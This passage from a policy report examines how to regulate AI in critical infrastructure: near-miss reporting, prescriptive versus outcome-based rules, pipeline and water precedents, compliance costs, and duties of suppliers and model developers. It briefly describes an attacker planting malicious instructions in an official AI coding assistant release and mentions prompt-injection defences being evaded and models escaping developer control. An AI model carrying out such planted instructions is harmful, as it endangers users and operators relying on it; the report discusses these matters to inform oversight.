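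Suppose instead that an engineer checks the relay manufacturer's manual and rejects the batch. None of the five rules requires a report in this case, though NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. But the database is still wrong, and an engineer at another utility may be too rushed to check the manual.

### Too many reports or too few

Near-miss reports could make an authority more likely to learn of a dangerous fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 companies use the same AI product, each has a 5% chance of encountering a dangerous fault in a given month, and one fault in 20 causes serious harm. If companies report only serious harm, the authority has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one report that month. If they report every dangerous fault, the chance is about 87%. The calculation assumes that the faults occur independently and that staff notice them all, so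 the true advantage would be smaller.

Reporting near misses would add to the queue of reports. CISA already expects dozens of CIRCIA reports a day on average, and it has fewer staff than in early 2025. If every rejected proposal from every AI agent counted as a near miss, the warning about the relay database could sit unread among thousands of trivial corrections. Filling out the forms would also leave the utility's staff less time to check relays.

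A baseline could require operators and suppliers to send a short notice within 24 hours if an AI system contributed to serious harm, or if they found a dangerous fault that other organisations probably share. The relay database error would meet the second condition even if an engineer had caught it. Operators and suppliers could report other near misses in a quarterly summary, limited to dangerous errors that got past at least one safeguard. Experienced engineers could usually apply that test, although they might disagree about what was dangerous.

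Protection from penalties would affect how much operators report. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian news coverage, companies in Australia that report promptly are expected to receive some protection. The FAA's waiver is a good model because it covers unintentional violations and sets a deadline for reporting. An operator that hid an incident would lose the protection, and customers could still sue over a blackout using evidence from outside the report. A complete amnesty would encourage more reporting, but a careless operator could then report the same failure every month without fixing it.

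Whoever receives a report needs duties as well. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. A one-hour reporting deadline would be pointless if the report went to such an inbox. NIS2 requires the authority or response team to answer an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on what to do. The utility would benefit most from learning whether anyone else had reported the same agent and, if so, which version.

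## Binding or voluntary, prescriptive or outcome-based

Operators gain little from reporting their own mistakes, so a duty to report AI failures probably needs legal force. The need is less clear for testing, human oversight and manual fallback.

Lawmakers also have to choose whether to make each requirement prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure to take, such as changing a device's default password before connecting it. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result to achieve, such as keeping water flowing for 48 hours with the AI switched off, and lets the operator choose the method.

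The argument for a binding baseline depends on five claims:

1. Failures harm people outside the company, so operators spend too little on preventing them.
2. Too few operators follow voluntary guidance.
3. A common minimum reduces the harm.
4. Requirements can stay valid while AI changes.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, even for small operators.

### Who pays for a failure

Suppose regular storm drills without the alarm assistant would cost the fictional utility $400,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a large blackout from 2% to 1%. A blackout would cost the utility $10 million in repairs and lost sales, and its customers $150 million in spoiled goods, closed businesses and medical emergencies. The drills would save the utility an expected $100,000 a year, less than they cost. If customers' losses are included, the expected savings rise to $1.6 million a year, four times the cost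 of the drills.

These figures are invented. Companies object that they already have good reasons to avoid failures. Outages bring lawsuits, angry customers and lost income. Computer Weekly reports that 31% of infrastructure organisations in Bridewell's British survey said cyberattacks had cost them revenue. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies in sectors including energy, banking and water, says its members are investing heavily to secure and modernise essential systems. An electric utility can also usually earn a return on approved equipment, which may encourage it to buy too much.

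But a utility normally earns no such return on drills or on the time an engineer spends checking a relay setting. Senior managers may also underestimate the danger. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its office network, and 62% planned to rely temporarily on manual controls. Among 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

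The two groups answered different questions, and the sample of security chiefs was smaller. Still, a board that hears only from its security chief would see little reason to pay for drills, even if the company bore the whole cost of a failure.

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked water systems in at least 12 American states, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The US government has tentatively blamed Iran. Greig (2026) reports that hundreds of systems were affected, in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. Many of the devices should not have been connected to the internet, and some had default passwords or none. Federal agencies had warned about these weaknesses for years.

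Critics of mandates reply that small operators lack money and staff more than willingness. In Concord, New Hampshire, remote and automated control lets the water treatment plant run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026). The superintendent knows that the connections give hackers more opportunities, but removing them would mean hiring more people, and a legal duty would not provide the money.

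Trade associations prefer help and cooperation. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* (2026) reports 12 proposals from several of them, including one to rebuild a forum for government and industry that closed in 2025. Companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them.

The White House has since begun a voluntary programme of this kind. Project Watershed 250 gives water utilities in Texas free security help from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Dragos, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*. It could reach rural utilities that would otherwise have no specialist. But the pilot covers one state for six months, and its results will inform any expansion. By contrast, an open letter from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others called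 for collective action to defend infrastructure but made no financial commitments, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

There is some evidence that binding rules change spending. In the Bridewell survey, 35% of organisations named regulation as the main driver of their security budget, up from 26% in 2025. Yet only 46% said they complied with Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework.

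Greig reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a White House requirement to list their networked operational technology (OT) and other connected devices, two years after the deadline. Tatyana Bolton, who heads the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, concludes that "guidance alone" has failed, but these lists were mandatory. The agencies' record suggests that a requirement without checks or consequences may achieve little more than guidance.

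### Whether a common minimum reduces harm

A rule against default passwords would have blocked some of the methods the hackers used in 2026, and an inspector could have checked compliance in minutes. The broader evidence that minimum standards prevent harm is weak. NERC's review of the grid's standards relied partly on professional judgement, and the British government's 2022 review measured whether policies had changed more than whether failures had been prevented.

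Binding rules do not stop every attack. Infosecurity Magazine mentions reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in July 2026, eight years after Britain's security regulations took effect. But nobody has publicly identified the plant, and it may have been too small for the regulations to cover.

A more troubling objection is that compliance can take time away from security work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a GAO report in which some companies said compliance took up to 50% of their security staff's time. That figure comes from panel discussions and is the top of a range, so it is weak evidence about a typical company. It also measures the burden of several overlapping rules more than the burden of a minimum standard.

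One remedy is reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's assessment. For example, a port terminal with a pipeline would not have to prove the same network protections to both the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Assessors applying an AI baseline could likewise accept evidence from existing audits and ask new questions only about the AI.

Some of those questions would be basic. In another SANS survey, 26% of AI systems used in industrial operations could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). An operator that does not know whether its AI can change a pump's speed cannot choose sensible safeguards. Requiring operators to find out would reduce that ignorance, even if nobody could calculate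 how many accidents it prevented.

### How pipeline rules changed form

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening. Before 2021, its cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary, and it did not track which companies followed them. In May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for about a week, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel.

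TSA issued two emergency directives within about three months, requiring operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and take specific protective measures. Oil and gas trade groups complained that some measures and deadlines suited office computers better than equipment that runs all day, according to CyberScoop. Restarting a pump controller to install a patch, for example, may interrupt fuel deliveries.

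In July 2022, TSA replaced the detailed measures with required outcomes, a change that PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributes to industry feedback. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running if attackers took over the office computers. They also had to control access, monitor for intruders and reduce the risk from unpatched software. Each operator submitted a plan for achieving this to TSA for approval. The plan has no set format, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), but once approved it binds the operator.

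The revised directive was still mandatory. TSA let operators choose their methods but kept the power to reject a weak plan. CyberScoop reports that the later directives eased the industry's concerns, which is good evidence that operators find outcome-based rules easier to accept, but not that pipelines became safer.

TSA has had less success in making the rules permanent. The directives expire unless it renews them each year. On 7 November 2024, it proposed a permanent regulation, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipelines, 73 freight railways and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. Most of the others would need a TSA-approved security programme with yearly evaluations.

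According to Livesay (*TSA official*, 2024), companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information influenced what TSA's proposed rule would require them to submit. Public comments closed in February 2025. By June 2026, more than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, TSA had not issued a final rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump's order to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the rule.

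The pipeline case supports the claim that outcome-based requirements can outlast changes in technology. If an operator installed an AI agent, it would still have a duty to keep fuel flowing when the office network failed, and it would have to revise its plan if the agent depended on that network. A rule on how often employees change their passwords would not help, because the agent may not use a password.

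However, outcomes are harder to judge than measures. TSA needs staff who can read a plan and recognise when its network separation would fail. A federal agency can assess plans for 115 pipelines, but probably not for tens of thousands of water systems.

Detailed rules can also stay valid if they do not name a technology. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends placing several checks between the AI and the controller. These would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. The checks are fairly prescriptive, but they would work whether the value came from a language model, a simple forecast or a typing error. Like fixed limits on relay settings, they would still miss a wrong value that looked normal.

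### How water rules failed in court

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to regulate water security through existing inspections, without writing a new regulation. States inspect public drinking water systems in "sanitary surveys", typically every three years. On 3 March 2023, EPA told the states that existing regulations required these surveys, or an equivalent process, to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology (OT).

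Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum on 17 April. They argued that it was really a new rule and that EPA had skipped the required public notice, according to JD Supra. Two industry bodies, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the litigation. MeriTalk reported that opponents also said suppliers would pass the cost on to customers.

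A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, before deciding the case, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, attributed the withdrawal to the litigation and encouraged states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily. As a result of the withdrawal, the court never ruled on whether the memorandum was lawful, and nobody learned whether the inspections would have worked.

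Some of the industry's criticism was reasonable. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) records the objection that the surveys would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states. NACWA represents public wastewater utilities, so it had an interest in avoiding the burden. But an inspector who knows wells and storage tanks may not recognise an insecure network, and would find it even harder to judge an AI model that sets chemical doses.

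The case also shows that an agency takes a legal risk if it tries to regulate AI by reinterpreting an old rule. That risk has grown since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A clear law from Congress would take longer to pass but would be much harder to overturn.

One of two competing models before Congress is the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, H.R. 2594, which would create an independent, non-governmental body to develop minimum cybersecurity requirements under EPA's oversight. The body's relationship with EPA would resemble NERC's with FERC in the electricity industry. In August, during the attacks, AWWA (2026) asked Congress to consider the bill and more federal funding.

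On 10 August 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar proposed the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let EPA assess water systems, write tiered standards and order systems to fix serious weaknesses, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA's Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*. Small systems would get more flexibility and priority for funding. Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, notes that Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards. AWWA's letter suggests that at least part of the industry now objects less to having rules than to who would write them.

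An industry-led body would include people who understand old pumps and small budgets, and utilities might be less likely to sue over rules they had helped to write. The grid's experience suggests that utilities could also delay or weaken requirements they disliked. The number of water systems is another difficulty. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems, about 90 times the number of companies in FERC's paperwork estimate for CIP-002-8. Many are tiny, so an early version could cover only the larger ones. Congress would also have to act soon, because bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and lawmakers will have to reintroduce them.

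### The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations

On 17 November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition published a report with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. The coalition's founders include Claroty, Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, which sell security products for industrial equipment. New requirements, and federal money to meet them, would probably increase demand for those products.

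The OT Cyber Coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security field. Its summary page, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, groups the recommendations into strengthening basic cybersecurity, helping operators use AI for defence, and keeping services running during disruptions. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), the report calls for stronger requirements to build security into products, protection for equipment that operators cannot patch, and better funding for operators with few resources. It also cites the SANS finding on manual operation.

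The report's emphasis on resilience is useful for an AI baseline because a utility needs a manual fallback after a hallucination as well as after an attack. But the report is mainly about attackers who use AI, so it provides less support for rules on an operator's own AI models.

John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were good advice but 15 or 20 years late. He argues that such documents underestimate the problem of old equipment, which operators sometimes cannot replace or even isolate without disrupting a service. His criticism applies most strongly to prescriptive rules. For example, requiring every utility to replace unsupported controllers within a year could cause the outages the rule was meant to prevent. Much of the problem would be avoided if utilities could instead use another measure with the same effect,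 such as a locked-down gateway in front of the old controller.

The coalition argued more explicitly for binding rules in October, but only for the government's own buildings. According to Greig, it asked CISA to order federal civilian agencies to name a responsible official, list their industrial equipment, separate networks and test backups. Such an order would not bind private utilities or city water departments, although the coalition expects it to influence them. Starting with federal buildings would also let CISA learn what the measures cost before anyone required them of small towns.

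### What operators can afford

Official cost estimates for recent American security rules vary widely because the rules require different things. The averages below are rough, since large companies would pay much more than small ones. None of the rules sets requirements for testing or supervising AI.

| Rule | Organisations covered | Estimated cost | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed: incident reports | About 316,000 | $1.4 billion to industry over 11 years | About $400 a year |
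| TSA's proposed rule: security programmes and incident reports | About 293 | $2.14 billion over 10 years | About $730,000 a year |

The Coast Guard's rule for ships and ports took effect in July 2025. It would add about $1.2 billion in costs, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine over what period.

TSA's proposal would cost about $214 million a year. If a shutdown like Colonial's cost the public $2 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown about every nine years. Large attacks are too rare to provide good statistics, so supporters and critics can reasonably disagree about whether the rule would prevent that many.

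The main difficulty for small operators is that many costs are fixed. Suppose a part-time security specialist and some monitoring tools cost $60,000 a year. In a town of 3,300 people, or about 1,300 households, that adds roughly $46 to each household's annual water bill. In a city with 100,000 households, it adds 60 cents. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that such differences in resources strongly affect how operators manage AI risks.

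The Water Cyber Shield Act would authorise $300 million a year for water security, but Congress would have to approve the spending separately. Divided equally among all public water systems, the money would come to less than $2,000 each, and wastewater plants would need a share too. If EPA concentrated it on 5,000 systems, each could receive $60,000.

Hospitals face the same problem of fixed costs. In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter security rules for electronic patient records and estimated that they would cost hospitals, clinics, insurers and contractors a total of about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. A large hospital group could share one security team among dozens of sites, while an independent rural hospital would have to hire or rent its own. Small banks are somewhat better placed, because supervisors already examine them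 and many rent their main software from companies that serve hundreds of banks. A shared product could be tested once for all the banks that use it, provided each bank checked its own settings.

Impact categories would keep down the cost of an AI baseline, because the expensive requirements would apply only to dangerous systems. A small operator could also avoid some of those requirements by limiting what its AI can do. For example, a water company might find it much cheaper to stop its AI from adjusting chemical doses than to prove that the AI adjusts them safely.

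The cost of manual fallback is harder to keep low. Concord would need more than twice its current staff to run its plant offline, so a requirement to be able to do so indefinitely could cancel the savings from automation. A 48-hour target would be more realistic, since a city could call in off-duty staff and borrow others from neighbouring utilities. Small operators would still need help paying for the drills.

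### Enforcement by contract

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard enforce a security standard through contracts rather than a general law. The contracts require banks to make shops follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers areas including encryption, passwords and software updates. A shop that ignores the standard may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. The largest merchants normally need a formal assessment, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

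The best-known compliance figures come from Verizon, which is not independent because it sells assessments. It reported in 2020 that 27.9% of the organisations it had examined the previous year met the whole standard when assessors checked them between annual assessments, down from 55.4% in 2016. An organisation failed if it missed a single control, so many of those that failed may have been reasonably secure. The decline still suggests that even a serious commercial threat does not keep companies fully compliant all year.

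Contracts would work less well for AI in a water plant than for card payments, because nobody can cut off a town's only water supplier the way a card company can cut off a careless shop. The shop's customers can also buy elsewhere, while the households that would suffer from a failure at the plant have no other supplier and no contract that lets them inspect its AI.

### Three ways to check compliance

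In self-attestation, an operator declares that it meets the requirements. In an audit, a regulator's staff examine the evidence. In third-party certification, an outside assessor examines it, and the operator usually pays for the assessment.

| Method | Main advantage | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Cheap enough for thousands of small operators | Problems the operator hides or does not know about |
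| Regulator audit | The auditor can compare operators and order changes | Failures between visits, and work that left no record |
| Third-party certification | Can supply more specialists than a small regulator employs | Changes after the assessment, and faults outside its agreed scope |

Self-attestation can fail even when everyone is honest. A security chief in the SANS survey could sincerely declare that the plant would survive a cyberattack, although the engineers who would have to run it by hand did not know whether they could. Such a declaration would be more useful to a regulator if a named executive had to sign it and attach the result of the last drill, since the executive would then have a personal reason to check with the engineers first.

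Audits by regulators are more reliable, but regulators soon run out of staff to do them. The Cipher Brief's *The Urgent Cyber Threat That Few in Washington Understand* reports that experts think EPA has far too few people to support tens of thousands of utilities. Random audits backed by fines would need fewer inspectors, but the fines would have to be very large. If ignoring a rule saved a town $60,000 a year and the regulator audited 5% of towns annually, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 million to make ignoring the rule unprofitable. A small town could not pay that. An order to fix the problem by a set date, with money to do so, would probably protect its residents better.

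A certificate's reliability depends on the assessor's independence and on how recent the assessment is. The retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment-card standard in September 2013. Within about three months, attackers had used a contractor's login to enter its network and had stolen details of some 40 million payment cards. A certificate for the maintenance agent could be outdated the day after it was issued if the supplier replaced the model. TSA's proposal would require outside assessors to be independent, which reduces the temptation to please a paying client but does not keep the certificate current.

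All three methods work better if the operator has to demonstrate something, for example in a fallback drill or a test login with an agent's account. Only 14% of the leaders in the SANS survey said they routinely carried out technical tests of their industrial security, so requiring such demonstrations in a baseline would be a real change from current practice.

### Which form suits which requirement

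The table assigns a form to each main requirement for systems in the high and medium impact categories.

| Requirement | Binding? | Form | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory and incident notices | Yes | Prescriptive: fixed fields and deadlines | Signed declaration, with audits of a sample |
| Passwords, internet exposure and AI account permissions | Yes | Prescriptive, with approved alternatives for old equipment | Scan or test login |
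| Limits on commands from AI | Yes | Outcome-based: no command can push equipment beyond safe limits | Test by an independent engineer |
| Accuracy and drift | Yes | Outcome-based: the operator sets a written threshold and acts when the AI misses it | Audit of results |
| Manual fallback | Yes | Outcome-based: the service runs for a set number of hours | Observed drill |
| Particular defences against prompt injection | No | Guidance that experts can revise quickly | None, though independent attack tests remain compulsory |

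Prescriptive rules suit measures that work almost everywhere and that an inspector can check quickly. For example, nobody benefits from letting each utility decide whether default passwords are acceptable. A common format for recording model versions also suits a prescriptive rule, because a regulator cannot look for a shared faulty model if every operator records versions differently.

Outcome-based rules work well for requirements that depend on the equipment, such as how long a site can safely go without control. The operator should propose the limit, but for high-impact systems someone outside the company should approve it, as TSA does with pipeline plans. Otherwise the operator could choose a limit it already meets.

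Defences against prompt injection should stay voluntary for now because researchers keep defeating them. A law that required a specific filter could force utilities to keep paying for it long after attackers had learned to evade it.

Small operators may prefer to be told exactly what to do, since they have nobody to write a plan or defend it to a regulator. A baseline could offer them a published set of measures and presume that anyone who follows it achieves the required outcome. For a small water company, the measures might be to let AI read the plant's data but never write to its controls, keep a printed operating plan, and practise using the plan twice a year.

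## Duties of suppliers and model developers

A utility can promise its regulator to test every new version of its maintenance agent, but it can keep that promise only if someone tells it about each one. The regulator can fine the utility after a blackout, but it usually has no power over the supplier that runs the agent, or over the model developer, which can change the agent's behaviour without knowing that the utility exists.

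### One model update at three companies

In this fictional case, the supplier's software calls the developer's model by a general name that always points to the newest version. Some time-delay fields in the relay database are blank. The old model left those fields for an engineer to fill in, but the new one treats a blank as zero. A backup relay with no delay trips at once and disconnects healthy lines along with the faulty one.

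| Time | Event | Model developer | Supplier | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The developer finishes testing the new version | Has the test results, but doesn't know that the model helps to set relays | Could read a public announcement | Knows nothing |
| Tuesday, 1 am | The general name starts leading to the new version | Knows the exact time | Has the version number in its logs, if anyone looks | Knows nothing |
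| Wednesday | The agent proposes 12 settings with zero delay | May hold a record of the request, but has no reason to examine it | Holds the log of what the agent read and proposed | Sees 12 proposals in the usual format |
| Thursday | An engineer approves the batch | Knows nothing | May see that the batch has left the queue | Knows what it approved, but not that a different model proposed it |
| Three weeks later | A fault on one line disconnects five | Knows nothing | Knows nothing until the utility calls | Sees the outage and must explain it |

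If only the utility has duties, safety depends on the utility's own check, even though it knows less about the change than the supplier or the model developer. Making the developer solely responsible would not work either, because the developer cannot test its model for every possible use and has never seen the utility's network.

A workable division of duties would make each company responsible for what it is best placed to know or change. The developer would identify each version, announce changes and disclose known defects. The supplier would test the whole product for its intended use, keep the logs and pass on the developer's warnings. The utility would still control the agent's permissions, the limits on relay settings and the manual fallback.

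### Binding suppliers through the operator's contracts

FERC can regulate software suppliers only through utilities, so it ordered a standard for utilities' purchasing. That standard, CIP-013, requires a utility to write and follow a plan for supply-chain security risks to its high- and medium-impact systems. According to Archer (2019), a security consultancy, the plan must address how suppliers report incidents, coordinate the response, disclose known weaknesses and tell the utility when someone's access should end. It must also cover remote access and checks that software is genuine. Texas RE, the regional entity for most of Texas, includes the risks of changing suppliers in its summary of the standard.

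However, NERC's *CIP-013-1* excludes "the actual terms and conditions of a procurement contract" and the supplier's performance from the requirement to carry out the plan. A utility could therefore ask for incident notices, be refused, sign anyway and still comply. The exclusion is practical, since a utility cannot force a supplier to agree and may need a part that only one company makes.

CIP-013 would probably apply when the fictional utility bought its alarm assistant, which runs in a medium-impact control centre. It would probably not apply to the maintenance agent, which is unlikely to meet the grid's 15-minute test. The topics CIP-013 requires concern security, so even the assistant's supplier would not have to report that a new model ranked alarms less accurately.

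Five years after CIP-013 took effect, FERC's auditors had found several gaps, and FERC (2025) concluded that utilities' plans could still be insufficient to identify, assess and respond to supply-chain risks. In Order No. 912, it told NERC to limit the time between assessing a product and installing it, and to make utilities reassess suppliers and products during a contract, track the risks they find and respond to them.

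FERC proposed requiring utilities to check that suppliers' information was complete and accurate. After written comments and a workshop in March 2025, it dropped the requirement and now only encourages the practice. This leaves a large gap for AI, since the supplier's own statement may be the only evidence a utility has about a model. But a small utility cannot check how a developer trained a model, so requiring it to do so would mostly produce paperwork.

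*2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes NERC's draft of the new standard. Before installing a product, a utility would need a new assessment if the last one was more than 24 months old for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. After installation, it would reassess the product periodically and when certain events occurred. NERC's deadline is May 2027, and the draft allows at least 18 months between approval and the date the rules apply. If NERC takes until its deadline, the rules cannot take effect before 2029.

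NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains that these assessments cover suppliers, products and services, while the existing vulnerability checks cover particular equipment. Assessing the product suits a model that serves many devices. But a model that changes monthly could go through 36 versions in the three years between assessments, so the events that trigger a new assessment matter more than the schedule. FERC gave the takeover of a supplier as an example of such an event. Replacing an AI model should also trigger a new assessment.

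### Terms that a baseline could require

The table applies six contract terms to the maintenance agent. The periods are illustrative.

| Term | What the supplier would agree to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of a new model, new instructions or a new data source, and immediate notice of an emergency fix | It can pass on only what the developer tells it |
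| Version pinning | Keep the agent on one dated model version until the utility has tested the next | The old version keeps its flaws, and the developer will eventually retire it |
| Access to logs | Provide the model version, the data read and the settings proposed within a day, and keep these records for a year | The logs may contain other customers' data |
| Incident notice | Warn the utility within 24 hours of a fault at any customer that could affect it | The supplier may not know how each customer uses the agent |
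| Test results | Share results on relay cases for every version, including failures | The supplier chooses the tests, so the utility needs some of its own |
| Exit plan | Return data in a usable format and continue the service for six months | This helps only if the utility has something to change to |

Version pinning would have prevented the blackout in the example, because the agent would have stayed on the old model until someone tested the new one. Pinning can also delay a security fix, which is the strongest objection to it. A contract could let the supplier make an urgent change immediately if the supplier told the utility and stopped the agent from proposing settings until the utility had repeated a short set of tests.

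### What a small utility can obtain

A small utility has little bargaining power. Forty hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $16,000, more than half the first year's price of an agent that costs $30,000 a year. The utility also has no contract with the model developer, so the supplier would have to negotiate with the developer on its behalf.

Some of the terms need little negotiation. Large developers commonly offer dated versions of their models to all business customers, so the utility can ask its supplier to use one. Anthropic has also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Test results for relay settings are much harder to obtain from the developer, which probably has none, but the supplier should have them if it sells the agent for that job.

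DORA, a European financial law, helps financial firms with little bargaining power by listing terms that their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. For services that support critical or important functions, these include audit rights, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded with standard DORA additions to their contracts, so a small bank can get terms that it could not have negotiated alone. It may lack the staff to use its audit rights, but European rules allow several banks to share an audit.

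An energy or water regulator could publish compulsory contract clauses, and small utilities could buy and test products jointly. Suppliers might raise their prices or stop selling to small customers. A utility that could not get acceptable terms could still let an AI agent open work orders without giving it access to relay settings.

### Supervising important suppliers directly

DORA also lets European authorities supervise technology companies that many financial firms depend on. The 19 companies the authorities chose in November 2025 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which host AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

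One of three European financial authorities leads the oversight of each company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, or about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. The recommendations are not binding, but the company has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the service, though this is hard to do when hundreds of banks cannot quickly replace the company.

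A supervisor can examine things that no single customer could. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, an assistant for programmers. The attacker got malicious instructions into the official product, which had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. A customer would have received the tampered version from the usual source, but a supervisor could ask how an outsider altered an official release.

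Direct European oversight has run for only about a year, which is too short to judge whether it prevents failures. In the United States, bank regulators have had the power since 1962 to examine companies that perform services for banks. They share their reports with client banks but not with the public, so the results are hard for outsiders to assess.

A test like DORA's suits a few very large suppliers. A company that sells a maintenance agent to a dozen utilities would probably never qualify, even if one bad update could black out a region. A regulator for critical operations would need to consider what a product can do as well as how many customers it has.

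### Putting duties on the product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, whoever buys it. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix weaknesses and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also take care when using other companies' components, so the alarm assistant's supplier could not ignore weaknesses in the developer's model. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

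The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives a small water company the same protection as a national grid operator, without the company having to negotiate for it. But the act covers only security and leaves accuracy to the EU's AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act covers online processing only where it forms part of a product, so it would apply to an alarm assistant that the utility installs, but probably not to a maintenance agent that the supplier sells purely as an online service.

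The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product. It is too early to tell how well this works. A model update that changes blank fields to zero would not require a warning, because no attacker is involved.

### Regulating model developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act instead requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management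 policy.

California's law concerns dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It is not aimed at problems like a mistaken relay setting, but it would still help the supplier a little because it requires developers to publish a new model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions.

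Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date information about each model's capabilities and limits. Freely available models are partly exempt. The requirement helps the supplier choose and test a model, but it does not give the utility a right to be warned before the model changes.

Developers reasonably object to going much further, because a company with a million business customers cannot approve each use and might ban all use of its models in critical operations to avoid liability. Duties to label versions, announce changes and report defects would take much less work, because the developer can do each of these once for all customers.

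### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US president to make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, specialised chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues more narrowly that data centres have no critical infrastructure designation and that no federal agency leads the response to attacks on them.

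The proposal relies on CISA's four-part test, which asks whether a sector has a common function, whether its disruption would do severe harm, whether existing rules are inadequate, and whether the sector would benefit from coordination. The case for severe harm became stronger when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A flaw in one widely used model could also spread to many products built on it.

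Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give AI companies a lead federal agency, a place in national risk planning and better access to intelligence about threats. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that designation can bring free security tools and help with incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to be the lead agency and says designation would bring the sector under CIRCIA's reporting duties. That may overstate the change, because many large AI companies could already fall within the information technology sector, and CISA's final rule will determine who must report.

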